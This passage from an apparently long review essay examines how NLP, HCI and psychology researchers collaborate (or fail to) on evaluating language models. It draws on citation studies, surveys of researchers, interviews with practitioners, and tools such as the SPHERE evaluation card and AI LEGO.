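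Truong and colleagues report that the social workers in their experiment consistently found prompts from the detailed template more realistic than the others. Both sets used examples written by experts, so the experiment compared more expert guidance with less. It was also small, with six people each reading five prompts of each kind. They came from the organisation that had helped to write the template, so they may have recognised their own ideas. Realistic prompts are only part of a good evaluation, and the comparison doesn't establish that the new benchmark is better at identifying the chatbot that helps social workers most.

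Microsoft's group has tested whether a language model could do some of the experts' work. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), they had OpenAI's o3 write definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, both from a single prompt and by having several copies of the model review the literature and act out a discussion between experts. Two human experts, one per concept, each spent about 15 hours comparing the results with definitions that the researchers had taken from published papers and put into the same format.

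The models' definitions scored at least as high as the published ones on most of the qualities the experts rated. For clarity, the single-prompt definition of digital empathy got 4 out of 5, the published one got 2 and the one from the simulated discussion got 1, while all three definitions of hate-based rhetoric got 1. But the papers hadn't been written for this format, which put the published definitions at a disadvantage. Both experts were also co-authors of the study.

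The experts also found problems that would affect annotators. One definition listed non-binary people under both gender and gender identity, with no explanation of how the categories differed. Another relied partly on searching for phrases such as "here for you" to detect emotional support. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models can provide a starting point but that human judgment remains essential. Their study compares drafts rather than teams, and they didn't test whether better definitions lead to better annotations.

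Other projects involve people outside research without comparing the results with those of a more conventional approach. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with three communities on criteria for judging images. They call their approach exploratory and don't recommend any one method.

The evidence that some of the methods work is stronger. Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive tests predicted model rankings better than randomly chosen items did, and the survey methodologists' experiments showed that the layout of a task changes the labels annotators give. But NLP researchers could learn either lesson from a published paper, so these results support borrowing methods from other fields at least as much as working with researchers in those fields.

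No controlled study seems to have compared mixed teams with single-field teams. Comparing their existing benchmarks wouldn't show which kind of team does better, because mixed teams tend to choose different subjects, such as wellbeing instead of mathematics, and may have more money or time. A fair experiment would give both kinds of team the same construct to measure and the same budget, then check whose benchmarks better predicted an outcome for real users, such as students' exam results. With ten teams of each kind, the difference would have to be very large, about 1.3 standard deviations, for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting it.

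A before-and-after comparison would be much cheaper. The experts' comments on ImpactBench have already led to changes in its definitions and examples. New experts could rate the same conversations under the old and new definitions to test whether agreement on supporting a learner rises above 44.4%. A rise would be evidence that the new definition is more reliable, but the team would still need real students to find out whether it is related to learning.

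## What stands in the way of collaboration?

Most NLP researchers seem to have little contact with psychology, judging by what they cite. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) traced about 3.1 million citations from nearly 77,000 NLP papers, using a program that sorts papers into 23 fields with 86% accuracy. Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%.

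Citations are a better measure of borrowing ideas than of collaboration. A psychologist can work for months on a benchmark whose paper cites hardly any psychology, and an NLP researcher can cite Cronbach and Meehl without having met a psychologist. Still, researchers who rarely read another field's work are unlikely to know whom in that field to ask for help.

### How varied are NLP's citations?

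Wahle's team summarised the spread of citations in a single number:

D = 1 − Σp²

Here p is the share of citations that goes to a field, and the sum runs over all the fields. D is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. It is 0 if every citation goes to one field and about 0.96 if all 23 fields get equal shares. With the shares above,

D = 1 − (0.818² + 0.076² + 0.028² + 0.026² + 0.010²) = 1 − 0.676 ≈ 0.32

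The remaining 4.2% of citations, spread over 18 fields, would hardly change the result.

According to the paper's abstract, the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to an all-time low of 0.31 in 2022. The body of the paper gives 0.31 for citations *to* NLP papers and reports a smaller fall, of 0.18 by 2020, for citations *from* them. The abstract's figure fits the citation shares better. In 2020, 83% of NLP's citations went to computer science, so the index for that year cannot have been above about 0.31. By either figure, NLP's citations became less varied, while the average field's became slightly more varied.

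The index barely changes with psychology's share, because computer science accounts for nearly all of the sum. If psychology's share doubled at the expense of linguistics, D would rise only from 0.324 to 0.325.

Psychology makes up a growing share of NLP's citations to fields outside computer science. Wahle and colleagues describe its rise as exponential and suggest that NLP researchers are making more use of psychological models of behaviour, emotion and wellbeing. In papers on applications of NLP, psychology receives 19% of the citations outside computer science. However, citations outside computer science fell from about 46% of all NLP's citations in 1990 to 17% in 2020. A field whose share of these outside citations doubled from 5% to 10% over that time would still have fallen from 2.3% to 1.7% of the total. NLP researchers also cite psychology 5 percentage points less than the average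 across fields, which includes psychologists citing each other.

The headline figure is no evidence that NLP and HCI are far apart, because the program counts HCI as part of computer science. An NLP paper that cited only HCI research would get a D of 0, the same as one that cited only machine learning. In their breakdown of computer science, Wahle's team discuss artificial intelligence, machine learning and information retrieval but not HCI.

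More recent data don't fill this gap. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) covers NLP, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024, and finds that researchers in each cite their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. NLP was the most isolated of the three. Some of this is normal for an established field. The share of NLP papers' citations that went to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020, but by 2022 NLP was only level with the average field.

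NLP researchers also tend to cite older work when they draw on fields outside computer science. According to *Citation Amnesia* (2024), most of their citations to computer science are to papers 4 to 10 years old, while the papers they cite from other fields are more often 10 to 20 years old. The pattern is roughly similar in evaluation, where the favourite sources on validity date from 1955 and 2001. Classic papers are a sensible place to start, but researchers who read only those may not know about later debates among psychometricians.

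There are signs that collaboration may be increasing. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) reports earlier findings that more researchers from outside the traditional NLP fields were starting to work on language models. Another review, *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 papers on language models from 2018 to 2023, in which HCI and effects on society were the two fastest-growing topics. But these topics can grow without mixed teams, since NLP researchers can write about users by themselves.

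### Most say they want more of it

Most NLP researchers say they value other fields, so dislike doesn't seem to explain the citation figures. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked whether NLP researchers should give higher priority to insights and methods from fields such as sociolinguistics, cognitive science and HCI. They also asked respondents to guess how many others would agree. A large majority agreed, but respondents greatly underestimated how large it was. Respondents also overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks.

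Researchers' mistaken beliefs about what their colleagues value could also be an obstacle. Michael and colleagues give the example of an early-career researcher who avoids an important topic because she thinks that the community doesn't value it and that reviewers will reject it. If many researchers reason like this, each sees the others avoiding the topic and concludes that she was right to avoid it. Publishing the survey is an easy way to correct such beliefs, though nobody seems to have checked whether it changed anyone's plans.

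The result needs some caution because the 327 respondents whose answers counted were about 5% of those eligible. Of these respondents, 58% worked in the United States and 37% had found the survey through Twitter. People who are unhappy with a field may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it, and 67% of the respondents agreed that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value. Some people agree with almost any survey statement, but that can't be the whole explanation, since only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in NLP.

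Respondents could also agree with the statement without giving up a publication, a month's work or a share of a grant. Its wording, "incorporating insights and methods", describes borrowing at least as well as working together. The survey closed a few months before ChatGPT came out, so opinions may have changed since then.

### Twelve interviews or twelve thousand items

The fields also disagree about what deserves publication, and this obstacle is harder to overcome. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate systems built on language models. Writing for an NLP audience, they felt it necessary to explain that 12 was not too few. They noted that such research is unusual at ACL conferences, but that their sample was typical of interview studies in HCI. They had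 stopped when several interviews in a row revealed no new problems, which qualitative researchers call saturation.

Whether 12 interviews are enough depends on the question. If a problem affects 20% of practitioners, and the 12 are a random sample, the chance that at least one of them has it is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. For a problem that affects 5%, the chance is only 46%. Twelve interviews are therefore a good way to find common problems, but a very poor way to estimate how common each one is. If six of the 12 mention a problem, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 79%. Harvey and colleagues say clearly that they were only trying to find common problems, but a reviewer used to benchmarks with thousands of items may judge the study as a failed attempt to estimate how common they are.

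Reviewers in each field have some reason to be suspicious of the others' methods. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 papers that presented a system for people to use with a language model, 21 from HCI conferences and 18 from NLP ones. Twenty of the HCI papers but only ten of the NLP papers tested how well the system served its purpose in use. Seven NLP papers included qualitative results, but these were case studies or selected examples, and the researchers didn't justify their choices. An NLP reviewer who has mostly seen qualitative work of this kind might well think that it is all anecdote. A psychometrician would find fault with both fields, because only five of the 39 papers had more than 30 participants and only one reported whether the items in its questionnaire gave consistent results.

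A further obstacle, specific to HCI, is that the field rewards novelty. The most detailed evidence comes from a neighbouring area and is only an analogy. For *Using HCI in Cross-Disciplinary Teams*, Agapie, Haldar and Galvez Poblete (2022) interviewed 17 HCI faculty members in the US who worked with health researchers. One said that simple text messages were very effective with many patients but weren't innovative enough for a paper at CHI. Health funders, by contrast, preferred proven technology. The same could easily happen in evaluation. Repeating the trial by Bean and colleagues with a current chatbot would be very useful, but it would involve no new method or design.

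Helping another field can also harm a researcher's career. One person whom Agapie and colleagues interviewed worried that too many "service consulting" projects would look like work for hire and weaken the case for tenure. A psychometrician who runs a standard item analysis on somebody's benchmark faces much the same problem, because the analysis may greatly improve the benchmark but contain nothing that a psychometrics journal would publish.

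Some of the disagreement is about what an evaluation is for. Rebecca Johnson, a researcher in the history and philosophy of science, argues in her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), that benchmarks partly create what they seem to measure. She objects both to tests that treat a model as an isolated predictor and to tests that prescribe how a model should behave. She wants evaluators to describe the range of a model's answers instead of reaching a single verdict. Her World Values Benchmark compares a model's answers with those that people in different countries gave to an international survey. Google's PaLM was closest to people in Russia and Vietnam, and furthest from people in the Netherlands, on whether they would mind having homosexual neighbours.

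A developer may find such a description interesting and still not know how to act on it. One practitioner told Harvey and colleagues that an instrument gives you a number, and then you have to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Johnson would presumably answer that nobody should expect a test to settle that, since it depends on whose values should count. But someone has to decide whether to release the model, and without a threshold, people who may know less about values than Johnson does have to make that judgment themselves.

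A permanent review track in which ACL and CHI referees judged the same papers would deal with some of these problems directly, but there seems to be none. ACL's North American conference made human-centred NLP its special theme in 2022, and ACL's shared reviewing system has since offered it as a subject area, so researchers have an obvious place to submit studies of users. However, the referees still come mainly from NLP. There is also no good evidence on whether interview studies have become easier to publish.

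### "Exploratory" is a bad word

Collaborators can also misunderstand each other without noticing, because they use the same words with different meanings. "Reliability" may mean the consistency of a measurement, the consistency of a model or the trustworthiness of its answers.

Even within psychology, "validity" can mean different things. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) distinguishes two traditions that meet in research on language models, one concerned with measurement and the other with experiments. Suppose a model writes, "I am anxious." A psychologist might show the sentence to participants in an experiment on how people respond to anxious messages. For her study to be valid, participants must read the sentence as anxious, and nothing else about it can explain their response. Another psychologist might treat the sentence as evidence that the model is anxious, which requires construct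 validity. If both call their studies valid, they are making different claims. The paper also notes that researchers often claim to measure a model's personality or moral reasoning without first establishing that their tests measure these things. So an NLP researcher who recruits a psychologist can't assume that the measurement will be sound.

The HCI researchers working in health had learned to choose their words carefully. A mentor had told one of them never to call her work "exploratory", because clinical researchers would not regard it as proper research. She called it "formative" instead, which they accepted. The word "efficacy" also caused difficulty. In HCI it could mean little more than a proof of concept, but health researchers expected a result that passed a specific threshold on a specific measure.

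Harvard's Ethical Tech Working Group dealt with this problem by asking. The group met weekly from 2017 to 2020 and included people from computer science, law, anthropology, art and other fields. In their editorial for *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), two members recall that people often stopped speakers to ask what they meant by a word, "because it means something different to me". The group discussed the ethics of technology, not evaluation, and its members' fond memories aren't evidence that their work improved. But asking takes a few minutes, and a team about to spend months measuring "helpfulness" could reasonably adopt the habit.

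Tutorials at conferences teach some of the vocabulary. In 2022 an ACL conference had one on the human-centred evaluation of explanations, which was a small collaboration in itself, since its presenters included Vera Liao from HCI and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. Two years later, Lalor and Rodriguez, who had helped to bring item response theory into NLP, were among the presenters of a tutorial on it, which mostly made the theory easier for NLP researchers to borrow. NLP researchers use item response theory more than they did, but they had several other reasons to, such as the cost of running large benchmarks, and nobody appears to have followed up the people who attended.

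Many researchers now ask a chatbot instead. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (Hayati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 researchers, each working across two fields, who used ChatGPT and its Deep Research mode for one to two weeks in 2025. The researchers found it useful for learning the terms and background of their second field. But only four were highly confident in that field, compared with twelve in their main one, so they were least able to check the answers in the field where they most needed help. The paper calls this an expertise paradox. The participants came from subjects as varied as chemistry and history, and only one, a sociologist, was working with NLP.

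The paradox probably applies to evaluation too. An NLP researcher can easily learn from a chatbot how to calculate Cronbach's alpha, but may not know to ask what a high alpha shows. A psychometrician would also point out that it doesn't show that a questionnaire measures one thing, or anything worth measuring.

### Published in 2026, about GPT-3

The models that Bean and colleagues tested were already old when their trial came out, and some of the work in Johnson's thesis was delayed even longer. She and her co-authors posted a study of the values in GPT-3's answers in March 2022, and a journal published a thoroughly rewritten version in March 2026. She built the World Values Benchmark during a year at Google Research, and her 2026 thesis reports its results for PaLM, a model from 2022.

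The delay in journal publication mattered less than it might have for the GPT-3 study, because other researchers had cited the preprint more than 240 times by the time the journal version came out. Preprints let mixed teams reach NLP readers quickly, but they help less with a psychologist's promotion if her department counts only journal articles.

Health projects, again a useful comparison, can take up to five years. One HCI researcher told Agapie and colleagues that someone who published only every five years wouldn't make much progress in HCI, and described having to be creative about which parts of a long project could be published early. An evaluation team could do the same by first publishing the definition of its construct and the evidence for its items, and later the results for particular models. The definition and the human data can remain useful after the results go out of date.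 For example, the survey answers in Johnson's benchmark are as useful for testing a model from this year as they were for PaLM.

This arrangement suits benchmarks and questionnaires better than user studies, whose results depend on what people do with a particular system. A team has to recruit patients again to find out whether they make better decisions with this year's chatbot.

### Seventy-three emails

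Harvey and colleagues had much more trouble finding people to interview than paying for their $75 gift cards, which came to $900 in all. The team emailed 73 practitioners they didn't know and got one interview. The other 11 participants came through professional contacts, social media and recommendations. Many of those who declined were worried about confidentiality agreements. By contrast, 28 of the 78 academics Agapie and colleagues wrote to were willing to take part.

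Another obstacle is that collaborators may not be paid for their time on joint research. One HCI researcher in the health study had a clinical partner whose whole salary was for hospital work, so the partner did the research on the side. The HCI researcher had spent four years building an app for him without funding and with little prospect of an HCI paper. Teams of NLP researchers and psychologists could have the same problem if only one side's grant pays for the work. The remedy is to budget for both salaries from the start, but this requires a funder who accepts both kinds of work. Some of the HCI researchers had found that they could not pursue their own research questions under a health grant.

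Most research with people also needs approval from an ethics board, whereas running a benchmark on a model usually doesn't. Microsoft's board approved the interviews by Harvey's team, and New York University's approved the survey of NLP researchers. The requirement protects participants. Applying needn't be a great burden for someone who has done it before, but an NLP team may not have, and the application has to cover what every field on the team wants to collect. One HCI researcher in the health study took photographs and talked to people to guide a design, then learned that the approved application didn't include this material and couldn't use any of it. The health collaborators had agreed to the work but hadn't thought of it as data.

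It is hard to say how much ethics review slows down evaluations of language models in general, because the evidence is individual stories, mostly from another field.

### Why practitioners write their own tests

In 2024, Harvey's team interviewed 12 people, mainly from large technology companies and AI start-ups, who measured representational harms. These harms occur when a system portrays some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them or ignores them. NLP researchers have published many instruments for measuring them, including the stereotype benchmarks StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. All 12 interviewees had encountered problems that prevented them from using public instruments, and no more than two of them used the same instrument.

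The practitioners often thought the instruments were poor. One found that many texts in a dataset meant to test for gender bias in hate speech detection merely contained words related to gender. Others found mislabelled examples. All 12 practitioners had rejected instruments that didn't fit their product. For example, a list of racial stereotypes may have little to do with what goes wrong in a workplace assistant.

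Other obstacles were unrelated to quality. Some companies couldn't send customers' data to an outside tool, and some couldn't use a dataset because of its licence. One practitioner's employer wanted a short list of tests to run before every release, "the 30 cases that should not fail", and it wasn't clear how to get these from a large benchmark. Another said it was hard to find time to look for existing resources, so the team usually made its own.

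Secrecy also makes collaboration harder. Developers seldom say what text they trained a model on, so when a model scores well on a public benchmark, outsiders can't rule out that it was trained on the test data. Half of the practitioners were uncomfortable with using public benchmarks at all for this reason. Many therefore built private tests from their company's own data, and academic researchers can't check these tests or learn from them. Some participants also declined to answer interview questions because of confidentiality agreements.

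Harvey and colleagues recommend that people who design instruments define the concept first, publish typical scores on well-known datasets, explain what a score of 0.3 means compared with 0.8, and build the instrument in parts that a company can replace. Part of this advice comes from pragmatic measurement, an approach from clinical research that aims to get practitioners to use good instruments. The advice seems sensible, but the team haven't tested whether instruments that follow it get more use.

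Several of the team, including Hanna Wallach, also worked on the four-level framework for measurement, and the team gave participants a list of seven qualities to discuss, with validity at the top. So it is not very surprising that validity came up so often. But the list didn't determine participants' answers, because reliability was second on it and they hardly considered reliability when choosing an instrument. Their lack of interest in reliability is itself a problem, since an instrument must be somewhat reliable to be valid.

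Psychologists and other social scientists add to the secrecy problem when they choose closed models for their studies. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* cites evidence that papers in the behavioural and social sciences rely disproportionately on closed models, although capable open models are available and make a study easier to reproduce. Closed models are convenient for researchers who don't want to run their own software. But the company may change or withdraw a model before anyone repeats the study, and an NLP collaborator can't inspect it to find out why it gave a strange answer. A mixed team with one good engineer can avoid these problems by running an open model, at least when the research question isn't about a particular commercial product.

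### Invited in year five

What collaborators can contribute depends largely on when they are invited. One HCI researcher in health described being asked to join a project in its fifth year, to test whether a finished product was usable. By then the team had decided what to build and for whom.

Studies of industrial teams describe similar problems. In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed four AI developers, two product managers and two designers about how they look for possible harms early in a project. The developers rarely passed on their technical decisions in a form the others could use. The teams relied on improvised documents, and the managers and designers had no systematic way to judge what harm a decision might do. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming. They report a lack of user research and risks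 to vulnerable users that went unseen until the product was released, and attribute these partly to resistance and inertia within organisations. Both studies describe testing in which people who understand users come in late or not at all, though neither is about benchmarks.

Social scientists who join a project late can do little except criticise. Engineers who say they have no time for social scientists may be picturing someone who finds faults in a finished test and leaves the engineers to fix them. The 2020 statement *Interdisciplinary Approaches to Understanding Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Society* warned that the exchange between computer science and the social sciences must not be "merely a one-way street". There is no good data on how often social scientists in evaluation only criticise. Some of the best-known critics of benchmarks, including Wallach and Blodgett, have gone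 on to develop their own methods.

Criticism can help if it comes early enough. Stanford set up a panel to comment on the ethical and social risks of proposed AI research. *ESR* (Bernstein, 2021) reports that 58% of the researchers who went through the process felt it had influenced the design of their project, and that all of the researchers were willing to submit future projects. This is another analogy, since the panel reviewed ethics rather than measurement, and the results are self-reported. Still, it suggests that a psychometrician who spent an afternoon on a benchmark proposal could influence its design before anyone had written the items.

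Wu's team built a tool, AI LEGO, to get people involved at that stage. Developers set out their plan in blocks, one for each stage of development. Colleagues without a technical background then go through the blocks using a checklist and imaginary users generated by a language model. In a test with 18 practitioners in six teams, people identified 195% more harmful design choices than with Google Docs and an existing worksheet. They also rated the harms as more likely to occur.

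The effect is large, but a longer list of harms isn't necessarily better. A language model can suggest people who might plausibly be harmed by almost any design, and Wu and colleagues couldn't check which of the harms would have happened, because nobody built the systems. AI LEGO is a prototype, and there is no evidence so far that companies have adopted it.

### A card with five questions

SPHERE, the project behind the review of 39 papers, takes a simpler approach to shared documentation. It is a one-page card on which researchers record how they evaluated a system that people use with a language model. Its questions are:

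1. What is being evaluated, the model or the whole system, and for which goal?
2. How is the evaluation conducted?
3. Who is participating, such as experts, intended users or a model judge?
4. When is it conducted, and over seconds, hours or months?
5. How is the evaluation itself validated?

The last two should be especially useful to an NLP researcher, who may never have had to decide how long a study should last. An HCI researcher who fills in the card has to say something about reliability, which most of the 39 papers neglected, except for agreement between raters.

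Ma and colleagues tried the card on four people. Two had written papers included in the review. They described how they would improve their evaluations, first without the card and again after filling one in. After using the card, both thought of adding a long-term study in real conditions. The other two were doctoral students, one in NLP and one in HCI, who each planned how to reproduce an evaluation from the other's field. One of them overlooked the automatic evaluation and the case study at first, but included both after seeing the card.

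This is encouraging, but everyone used the card on their second attempt. People often notice new things when they look at a paper again, so a fair test would have given half of them a second look without the card. Four people are also far too few to show how well the card works in general.

There is also no evidence yet of how many researchers use SPHERE. Its makers worry, with good reason, that people will fill it in only for show. They cite interviews about datasheets, a similar form for describing datasets, in which many practitioners saw the paperwork as a distraction from more important tasks and some wrote as little as they could. Model cards, which describe what a model is for and how it performed in tests, have had much more success, and AI companies now routinely publish some version of them with new models. But an engineer can write a model card without talking to anyone from another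 field, which may be one reason they spread.

The SPHERE card records who takes part in an evaluation but not who designed it, so a team can fill in every line without saying whether a psychologist or an HCI researcher influenced what they measured. One more line would let readers tell whether researchers from different fields designed the evaluation together or one field borrowed another's method, without guessing from the authors' affiliations.
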